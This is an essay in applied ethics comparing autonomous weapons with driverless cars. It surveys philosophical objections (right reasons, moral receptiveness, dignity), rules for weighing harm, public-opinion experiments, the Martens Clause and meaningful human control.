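Purves and colleagues ask us to imagine a sociopath who joins an army that is defending its country. He never sees harm to others as a reason against doing something, though he is not a sadist. He likes following orders, keeps to the rules of distinction and proportionality, and kills scores of enemy soldiers. They argue that anyone who is uneasy about sending him to war should be uneasy about sending a machine that is equally unmoved by harm. Armies cannot always screen out such people, but failing to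 do so is very different from choosing to deploy them.

Dombrovszki objects to the first premise. Just war theory traditionally requires leaders to have a right intention when they take a country to war, and soldiers act under a chain of command, so it may be enough for commanders to give their orders with the right intention. Developers also want a machine that follows directions without feeling anything, so its likeness to the sociopath is deliberate. On this view, the people who designed and launched the weapon may have acted for excellent reasons, such as ending an invasion with fewer civilian deaths. A critic can reply that these reasons explain the launch but not why the weapon killed one man and not the man beside him, though the same is true of a gunner who shells a trench.

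Neither a shell nor a landmine has reasons, yet nobody compares them to sociopaths. Purves and colleagues answer that an autonomous mine would choose whom to kill, unlike an ordinary one. They accept that a mine able to tell soldiers from civilians would therefore be open to a serious objection that does not apply to a cruder mine, although it would be better in that it would spare civilians.

This is hard to believe. Suppose engineers add a sensor that stops a mine from exploding under a child. Everyone the new mine kills would also have been killed by the old one, and it is difficult to see what extra complaint they have. If the sensor is too simple to count as choosing, we need to know how much more a machine must do to count as choosing while still being unable to act for reasons. Robillard's charge of incoherence is stronger here than it was against Sparrow.

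The sociopath may also be a misleading comparison. Part of our unease is that he is a person and ought to care, whereas a machine is not at fault for not caring. Another part is probably fear of what he would do if he had no orders to follow. That fear applies to machines too, but the example is supposed to exclude it, since he always follows the rules.

Purves and colleagues claim only a pro tanto reason against autonomous weapons, one that other considerations could outweigh, for example if machines made significantly fewer moral or practical mistakes than soldiers. Their argument therefore raises the standard that Arkin's robots would have to meet, but it does not justify banning robots that meet it.

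### Moral receptiveness

Eggert's own objection concerns the people who create and deploy these machines:

1. We owe it to one another to entrust moral judgements only to agents who can want to do the right thing.
2. Wanting to do the right thing is part of moral receptiveness.
3. Existing AI systems lack moral receptiveness.
4. So we have a reason not to let them decide whether and whom to harm.

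Moral receptiveness has three parts: the ability to perceive the moral features of a situation as moral, the ability to reason about them, including when values conflict or the situation is unfamiliar, and a desire to get moral decisions right, together with scruples about getting them wrong. Eggert thinks that some decisions should be difficult. A program that followed a moral rulebook perfectly would not be troubled by letting one person die when that is the only way to save five, but a person ought to be, because the loss is real even if the choice is correct.

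We would not appoint a psychopath as a criminal judge, and Eggert thinks we have the same kind of reason not to give such decisions to a machine. If a person lacks moral receptiveness, that is a reason to keep these decisions from them too. Machines can still do tasks that don't require receptiveness, such as sorting recycling.

This argument has an advantage over the right-reasons objection because it places the duty on people and does not require the machine itself to have done wrong. But it applies only if the machine makes a moral judgement. In the example of the radar site beside a market, the commander made the moral judgements before launch, and the weapon only had to match a radar signal. Eggert's argument is much stronger against a weapon that must determine whether a man in a doorway is surrendering.

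Eggert also worries that a forbidden act might seem permitted once a machine does it. In the footbridge version of the trolley problem, pushing the man may be wrong partly because of the attitude of the person who pushes, who is using him as a means. A robot arguably has no such attitude, so its push would lack part of what makes the human's push wrong. It might then seem permissible to have a robot push the man, even though we may not push him ourselves.

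A similar problem arises in war. A pilot may be justified in bombing a weapons factory even if the pilot foresees that some civilians nearby will die, but is not justified in killing civilians to spread terror. If an autonomous weapon destroys a factory and kills civilians, and nobody can find out what it was aiming at, we cannot tell which case it resembles.

Eggert suggests focusing on the rights of the people at risk, perhaps with a rule that the weapon must never kill civilians. That would protect civilians whatever the machine's objective, but it is stricter than the law of war, which permits some unintended civilian deaths. A simpler answer for the footbridge case is that whoever stations a robot there to push someone has already decided to use that person as a means, and is as much to blame as if they had pushed the person themselves. This answer fails only if nobody foresaw what the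 robot would do, in which case the responsibility gap remains.

### The dignity of the person killed

A soldier whom the enemy may lawfully kill might still object to dying by a machine's decision. One version of the argument from dignity is:

1. A decision to kill someone respects their dignity only if whoever makes it can appreciate the value of a human life.
2. Only a conscious being can appreciate this in the way that matters.
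3. Autonomous weapons are not conscious.
4. So a weapon that decides to kill someone violates their dignity, even if a soldier could have killed them permissibly.

Closer To Truth's *Non-Conscious on Conscious Violence* bases this objection on machines' lack of consciousness, but allows that they might value human life in some other sense. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins appeal instead to a "martial contract" in which soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other humans. They argue that an army that sends a machine breaks this contract and disrespects the people it targets.

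Conventional weapons are again the main difficulty. Sparrow argued in *Robots and Respect* that autonomous weapons fail to express respect for the enemy. Jenkins and Purves (2016) replied in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* that accepted weapons do not really differ in this way. A gunner who shells a map reference at night may never think about anyone there as an individual. There is a better answer under the contract version, which Jenkins and Purves later helped to write, since the gunner is at least a human being who decided to fire. But a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has also made a decision, and it is unclear why the contract should require a person to make the later, narrower choice of target.

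The people a more accurate weapon would spare also have dignity. A soldier who kills out of hatred may fully understand the value of a life and be glad to end it, and dying that way does not seem more dignified than being killed by a machine. A defender of the dignity argument can say that both deaths are indignities, but dignity then becomes one more consideration to weigh against the number of people killed.

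### Could a machine recognise moral reasons?

The right-reasons argument and Eggert's both depend on the premise that machines cannot recognise moral reasons, or at least cannot yet. Recent work on artificial moral agency makes the stronger claim, that they cannot do so even in principle, much harder to defend. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that an entity could act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality without having any experiences. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything. On this view, desires and intentions can also guide action without being felt. If so, a machine's lack of feeling does not prove that it cannot act for a moral reason.

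Semler does not claim that any existing system has these abilities. Some can already use moral words appropriately, but having a concept plausibly takes more, such as being able to combine it freely with others and to tell a moral rule from a mere convention. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* adds that moral judgements are where "thought becomes practical", so a system that works out what a theory recommends has not necessarily made a moral judgement. Some language models came close to the average human answer in the Moral Machine's dilemmas, but this is weak evidence of moral judgement for the same reason. Such models' answers can also change considerably with an assigned persona. This does not show that the models lack moral concepts, since people can play a part too, but their answers do not show that moral reasons would guide what they did with a weapon.

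So the premise is better stated as a claim about present machines, and it could become false. Sparrow's fourth premise would then need another look, because it rests on the assumption that a responsible machine must be able to suffer. If Semler and Cogley are right, a machine could answer for its acts and still have no welfare to lose, so sending it in a soldier's place would save a life after all. The version of the dignity argument that depends on consciousness would still stand, since it is compatible with a machine responding to reasons. But its defenders would have to explain why a machine that understood why it should spare someone, and did so, would still be the wrong kind of thing to make that decision.

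## Whether rules for cars carry over to weapons

Philosophers and engineers have written most of their detailed rules for cars, but most of their objections to letting machines make life-and-death decisions are about weapons. If both machines raise the same moral problem, armies could use the rules written for cars, and carmakers would have to answer the objections raised against weapons.

An army could adopt a rule designed for cars only if its weapons had the same moral relation to the people they endanger as cars do, served the same aim, and were subject to the same authority, and none of these conditions is fully met.

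A pedestrian normally has full moral protection against harm, whereas an enemy soldier in battle has lost much of it, at least in law. It is less clear that the machines differ. Sparrow thinks the strongest form of the objection that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity depends on seeing the robot as the killer. If the weapon is only the means by which a commander kills, the objection must rest on conventions about what respect requires. Likewise, a car might be the agent that endangers a pedestrian or only the means by which a company does so. Whichever view is right presumably applies to both machines, so the difference in the moral relation comes from the victim.

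The aims differ more plainly, because weapons are built to hit their targets and cars to avoid hitting anyone.

The authority to set rules is a less obvious problem. A parliament that sets a rule for cars governs nearly everyone the rule endangers, and most of them can vote. The farm workers beside an enemy radar site have no vote in the attacker's country. In Gogoll and Müller's argument, road users accept a rule because they may be the passenger one day and the pedestrian the next, but that reason does not apply to the farm workers. Only treaties and customary law bind both sides in a war, so a vote at home cannot give an army this authority.

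### Eggert's double divergence

Eggert argues that designers of autonomous cars and weapons would be wrong to just copy the rules that apply to people. On a widely held view, the same moral principles apply to people in every setting, so the principles that determine when you may injure a burglar also determine when a soldier may kill an enemy. Eggert argues for a "double divergence" in the case of machines. Cars and weapons need different rules from each other, because a car should minimise harm overall while a weapon may attack only people who are liable to be harmed. Each machine also needs different rules from the person it replaces.

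The argument that autonomous cars need different rules from human drivers starts from the idea that morality lets people give their own lives some priority. Someone who could save five strangers only by dying may refuse. A state, however, must count every citizen's life equally. If it therefore forbids cars to favour their passengers, your car is not allowed to give your life the priority you could have given it as the driver.

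This conclusion may well be right, but because of the state's duty to be impartial, not because the car is a machine. A bodyguard may put a client's life ahead of a stranger's, within limits, so it seems that people can pass on their permission to favour themselves, perhaps even to a car. The state's duty prevents the car from receiving that permission, and it also applies when the state writes rules for human drivers. Traffic law gives no driver a general licence to endanger strangers for the driver's own safety, although a court may excuse someone who does so in a panic.

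Eggert argues that soldiers who kill someone not liable to harm can be partly excused, because they often act under duress or with very little information. Excuses do not apply to a weapon, because it cannot be blamed. Eggert concludes that weapons may not do what would be excusable but not justified in a soldier, and that their rules must be considerably stricter.

But an excuse only reduces the blame; it doesn't change the rule. A frightened conscript who shoots a farmer at a checkpoint has still done something impermissible, and the same rule against shooting the farmer applies to a weapon. Eggert's argument does show that designers should not copy what soldiers actually do. If designers trained a weapon on recordings of troops at checkpoints, they would turn mistakes we forgive into a policy, and they would have chosen it calmly, without being in danger themselves.

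Cars and weapons may also differ less than they seem to. A driverless army truck taking supplies through an occupied town should brake if a child runs into the road, as it would at home. If an enemy soldier steps out and aims a rocket at it, its programmers may let it drive straight at him. The truck has the same software and destination in both cases, but only the soldier is liable to harm. One principle covers both responses: people who are not liable should not be harmed unless this is the only way to prevent something much worse. Cars and weapons seem to need different software because they usually meet different people, even though the same morality governs both.

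In war, that defence of a single morality has the awkward consequence that an unjust invader could have no legitimate human targets among the defenders, however reliably its weapons recognised uniforms. Michael Walzer defended the traditional view that soldiers on both sides may attack each other, whichever side is in the right. Jeff McMahan, who thinks one morality governs all harming, rejects this. On his view, soldiers who resist an unjust invasion have done nothing to lose their protection from attack, any more than a householder who fights off a burglar has.

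No government will program its weapons on the assumption that its own war is unjust, so the law treats both sides alike. Under the law, whether someone may be killed generally depends on whether they are a combatant, not on whether they are responsible for the danger. Kauppinen's test for road users is whether they acted voluntarily and could have known the risk. Applied to war, it would protect many conscripts whom the law allows an enemy to kill. A weapon that follows the law therefore does not follow the theory of liability proposed for cars, and an army that defends its weapon has to defend the legal standard.

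### Adding up harm when someone is a target

Suppose an enemy gun crew of four is about to shell four of the attacker's soldiers, each of whom would have a 70% chance of dying. A missile has an 80% chance of killing the whole crew in time and exposes one civilian to a 10% risk of death. A bomb has a 95% chance of killing the crew and exposes ten civilians to a 12% risk each. The figures are invented, and bold marks the option each rule selects.

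| | Hold fire | Missile | Bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths in the gun crew | 0 | 3.20 | 3.80 |
| Expected deaths among the attacker's soldiers | 2.80 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Expected civilian deaths | 0 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| Total for everyone | **2.80** | 3.86 | 5.14 |
| Total without the gun crew | 2.80 | **0.66** | 1.34 |
| Highest risk to any person | **0.70** | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Highest risk to anyone outside the gun crew | 0.70 | 0.14 | **0.12** |

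A weapon that minimised total harm would hold fire and let the crew shell the soldiers. This position is coherent, and some pacifists might welcome it, but it forbids many attacks that the law of war allows. If the total excludes harm to the crew, the missile is the best option, which is a more plausible result. The rule of minimising harm can therefore help to choose between ways of attacking a lawful target. This use resembles the duty in Article 57 to choose methods that keep civilian harm low.

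A rule that minimises total deaths cannot by itself justify attacking the gun. If the total included only civilians, holding fire would always score best, so someone must first decide that stopping the gun is worth the risk to civilians. Counting everyone except the gun crew avoids this problem because the total then includes the attacker's own soldiers, but it treats a soldier's death and a civilian's death as equally bad. This equal weighting is a moral judgement that the law of proportionality doesn't provide.

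Maximin does worse. If the rule counts the gun crew, the weapon holds fire, because the people worst off under either attack are the crew it is trying to kill. If the rule leaves the crew out, the weapon drops the bomb, because that lowers the highest risk to any other soldier or civilian. The bomb lowers that risk only from 14% to 12%, but it raises expected civilian deaths from 0.10 to 1.20. Keeling's objection that maximin ignores how many people bear a burden is even more serious here, because the people who bear it are civilians on the other side.

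### Parts of a planner that a weapon could use

The equality term in Geisslinger's planner, which penalises differences between people's risks, could make a weapon favour attacks that endanger civilians. Suppose a target faces a risk of 0.9 and a civilian faces none. With weights of 1, the total-risk term is 0.45 and the equality term is 0.90, for a sum of 1.35. Raising the civilian's risk to 0.5 changes the terms to 0.70 and 0.40, for a sum of 1.10. Lower sums are better, so if the worst possible injury is the same either way, the attack that endangers the civilian scores better. A designer could apply the term to civilians alone, but it could still favour raising some civilians' risk to bring it closer to that of others.

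The responsibility term has a different problem when applied to weapons. It can discount a reckless pedestrian's risk almost to zero, but Geisslinger corrected the version that could make the weight negative, so hitting the pedestrian doesn't improve the car's score. A weapon's scoring formula needs something like a negative weight for its target, because otherwise firing wouldn't improve its score. Recklessness makes a pedestrian liable at most to bear danger that somebody has to bear, whereas a weapon may deliberately hit a lawful target.

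A maximum acceptable risk carries over better, provided it protects only people who are not targets. The value of a target could then not justify putting one civilian in extreme danger. But the limit could not replace proportionality. If it were a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per person, it would allow an attack that exposed 5,000 civilians to that risk, with five expected deaths, whether the target was a headquarters or an empty truck.

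Designers would also have to change what happens when every option exceeds the limit. Geisslinger's car then takes the least dangerous path, because a moving car must follow some path, but a weapon can usually hold fire. Holding fire may leave the attacker's soldiers in danger, as braking may leave a pedestrian in danger, but uncertainty about the target is a strong reason to accept that risk. Holding fire by default therefore resembles Hölzer's rule that a car should brake unless another action is justified.

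Dombrovszki thinks people apply a double standard to the engineering of autonomous cars and weapons. Hackers could take over a car as well as a weapon, and a malfunctioning car can kill a crowd. City driving also requires judgement, for instance when a police officer waves traffic through a red light or everyone else is driving slightly over the speed limit. Dombrovszki doubts that this will be easier for software than telling a civilian from a uniformed soldier.

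The comparison is fair for uniformed soldiers in the open. But road users mostly want a car to detect them and predict what they will do, while fighters often try to deceive a weapon's sensors. Dombrovszki concedes that fighters use camouflage and mimicry, but argues that everyone has an interest in a clear distinction between combatants and civilians. Guerrillas who survive by hiding among civilians have the opposite interest. A good safety record in traffic is therefore weak evidence of how similar software would perform in a war.

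### What experiments on public opinion have found

The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons in 2013 and found that about 55% opposed them. Opposition was stronger among military personnel, veterans and their families than among the general public, and strongest among active-duty troops (Carpenter 2013, *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*). This suggests that opposition does not come only from people unfamiliar with war.

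Michael Horowitz then tested whether the opposition depended on how researchers described the weapons. Among respondents given no context, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and about 15% were unsure. Other respondents read that the weapons would protect American troops, or read whether they were more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) concluded that opposition was "contextual" and that it was too early to say these weapons violate the public conscience.

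Carpenter objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that the experiment described only possible advantages. No respondents read about weapons that malfunctioned or slaughtered civilians. Horowitz replied that most people started out opposed, so the informative test was whether anything would reduce their opposition. The design is reasonable for testing whether opinion can move in favour of the weapons, but it cannot show how far opinion would move in a real debate, where people would hear both sides.

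In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka studied the role of accuracy. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations operation against Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria. A commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can use either a drone that a person flies remotely or one whose software chooses what to hit. Respondents said which drone the commander should use.

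Only 7% of respondents chose the autonomous drone when they read nothing about its accuracy. The odds of choosing it doubled when they read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. The odds were about ten times higher again when the remotely flown drone was modestly more likely to make this mistake. These odds imply that very roughly 13% chose the autonomous drone in the second case and 61% in the third.

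A much larger difference in accuracy raised the share of respondents choosing the autonomous weapon only to about 66%, not a statistically significant increase. So about a third still chose the remotely flown drone when it was far more likely to hit civilians. Some may not have believed the figures, but others probably objected to an autonomous weapon however well it performed.

The low starting figure partly reflects beliefs about accuracy. In a separate survey, 300 people who received no risk figures estimated a 55% chance of misidentification for the autonomous drone and 37% for the human-piloted one. Those who thought the risks were roughly equal still tended to prefer a human pilot.

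The researchers also tested two of the philosophers' objections. Telling respondents that officers would answer for unlawful deaths did not increase support for the autonomous drone. Yet in another survey, of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought legal accountability would be harder to establish for such a drone. In the same survey, 41% thought it less ethical for a program to do the killing, but 71% thought this made no difference to human dignity. People who cared more about dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many of them seemed to set this concern aside when the drone was more accurate. The dignity argument may still be sound, but its defenders cannot assume that it is widely shared.

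This experiment improves on trolley surveys because it gives people risks to compare. But it shares a weakness with the Moral Machine. Respondents had to pick one of two strikes, so their answers do not show how many would have preferred not to bomb the village.

The effect of accuracy does not seem to be limited to Americans. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a later experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, found that information about risk had similar effects in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, and Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. But results vary with the scenario. Arai and Matsumoto (2023), in *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, expected people to be less willing to use autonomous weapons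 and found the opposite.

In a January 2026 survey, 9,000 people in nine countries rated six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) report in *Beyond Killer Robots* that the autonomous defence system got the lowest rating in every country, but its average was below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89.

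The best predictor of support, even for that system, was a belief that AI benefits society in general. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was associated with lower support, but only about a quarter as strongly. People therefore seem to apply their attitudes about civilian AI to weapons, whether or not the same moral rules apply to both. A good experience with driverless taxis might make someone more willing to accept an autonomous weapon, though it is a poor reason to accept one.

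### The public conscience in the law of war

Public opinion may have a legal standing for weapons that it lacks for cars. In cases that treaties do not cover, the Martens Clause, named after a Russian diplomat at the 1899 Hague peace conference, keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". Additional Protocol I repeats the clause. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that many people find fully autonomous weapons "shocking and unacceptable", and that states should consider this when deciding what the public conscience requires.

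Traffic law has nothing like the Martens Clause. A British court deciding whether a carmaker was negligent would not survey drivers about what is reasonable. But even the Martens Clause refers to conscience, not majority preference. Carpenter compares autonomous weapons to torture, which more people support when asked to assume that it will work, though they may still think it wrong. Carpenter thinks researchers should ask neutral questions and study people's reasons. In the 2013 survey, most supporters of the weapons wanted to protect their own forces, while opponents more often cited moral principles.

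People's reasons are better evidence of conscience than percentages, but that does not settle the matter in Carpenter's favour, because someone who switches to the autonomous drone because it will kill fewer villagers may also be acting on conscience. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) found that moral conviction was common in American attitudes to these weapons, but that people opposed them for different reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. If the weapons became clearly more accurate than soldiers, conscience might give people reasons both to support and to oppose them.

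The clause describes protections that people keep when no treaty covers their situation, so it seems that widespread revulsion could support a new restriction, but widespread approval could not cancel an existing one. Even if 66% of Americans favoured an accurate autonomous drone, its users would still have to obey the rules of distinction and proportionality. Lawyers disagree about how much force the clause has on its own, and a survey of Americans does not measure the conscience of the Nigerian villagers. Public opinion cannot decide the argument for a ban, but the clause gives it a role there that it does not have in a negligence case.

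### Meaningful human control

Some ideas have moved from weapons to cars. One is "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 began calling for over weapons in 2013. A person who presses a button whenever a screen prompts them to does not have meaningful control. According to Jungherr and colleagues, meaningful control depends on whether the person can understand what the system is doing, monitor it, step in when something goes wrong and be responsible for the outcome.

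In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an account of meaningful human control that applies to both weapons and cars. Its tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Its tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who understands its abilities and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

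A system can meet these conditions without a person holding a steering wheel or approving each shot. A driverless car can be under meaningful human control if it responds to the reasons behind traffic rules and someone at the company properly understands how it will behave. A car with a person at the wheel may still fail to meet the conditions, for example if its software drives for an hour and then gives an inattentive driver one second to prevent a crash. The driver could intervene in theory but could not realistically have stopped the crash, so it would be unfair to trace it to them.

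The conditions also explain what can go wrong even when a machine works exactly as its software specifies. A driverless car that stops in front of an ambulance because it has detected an obstacle does not track people's reasons for wanting it to stop safely. A circling weapon that destroys a radar and kills two farm workers after the air force has cancelled the raid does not track the commander's reasons for the attack.

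The account applies to both cars and weapons because it concerns the people behind a machine, but it requires different things of them in practice. Designers can build most of the reasons for good driving into a car beforehand, since the purpose of a red light does not change during a journey. Reasons for an attack can disappear within minutes, so a commander may have to keep a radio link or let the weapon operate only briefly. Requiring a person to approve every manoeuvre would make a car more dangerous, because the person would respond too slowly. A pause before an attack usually does less harm, except in cases such as a missile approaching a ship.

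But the account does not include a rule for distributing harm. A passenger may want the car to hurry while a cyclist wants it to wait, and the tracking condition helps only after someone has decided whose reasons are relevant. The account sets a condition for delegating a decision to a machine, but a carmaker or an army must still justify what the machine will do.

### The right-reasons objection on the road

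The objection that machines cannot act for the right reasons might apply to cars as well as weapons. Purves and colleagues recognized this problem, noting that many people who are horrified by autonomous weapons look forward to driverless cars. They hoped that their own argument against the weapons would not count against the cars too.

Purves and colleagues reply partly that the objection gives only a pro tanto reason against using autonomous cars, which could be outweighed if the cars make fewer factual and practical mistakes than people. In 2015, they could cite Google's cars, which had driven 700,000 miles without an accident, a distance over which a human driver might have had about 2.5. Waymo's record since then makes this reply much stronger, while nobody has comparable evidence for weapons. But the same reply could apply to a weapon with an equally good record, so it does not identify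 a moral difference between cars and weapons.

A defender might say instead that an army deploys a weapon to decide whom to kill, whereas a car company wants only to carry people. Dombrovszki replies that cars sometimes have to make life-and-death decisions too. They do so even in ordinary traffic, since a small change in lane position can alter who dies across a million journeys. But a computer that times traffic lights also affects how many pedestrians drivers kill, and nobody thinks it has to care about them. If every such choice must be made for the right reasons, the objection condemns that computer too.

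The objection is more plausible if it covers only decisions that select a particular person to harm. An ordinary driverless car rarely makes such decisions, and designers can make them rarer still by having the car brake in its lane instead of comparing possible victims. The objection would apply to a car programmed to choose which of two pedestrians to hit, and to a weapon that selects people. It would mostly not apply to a weapon that dives at a radar signal, because the commander has already judged whether anyone near the radar may be put at risk. Purves and colleagues wanted an objection that would separate weapons from cars, but their argument works better as an objection to any machine that selects people to harm, which includes some cars and excludes some weapons.
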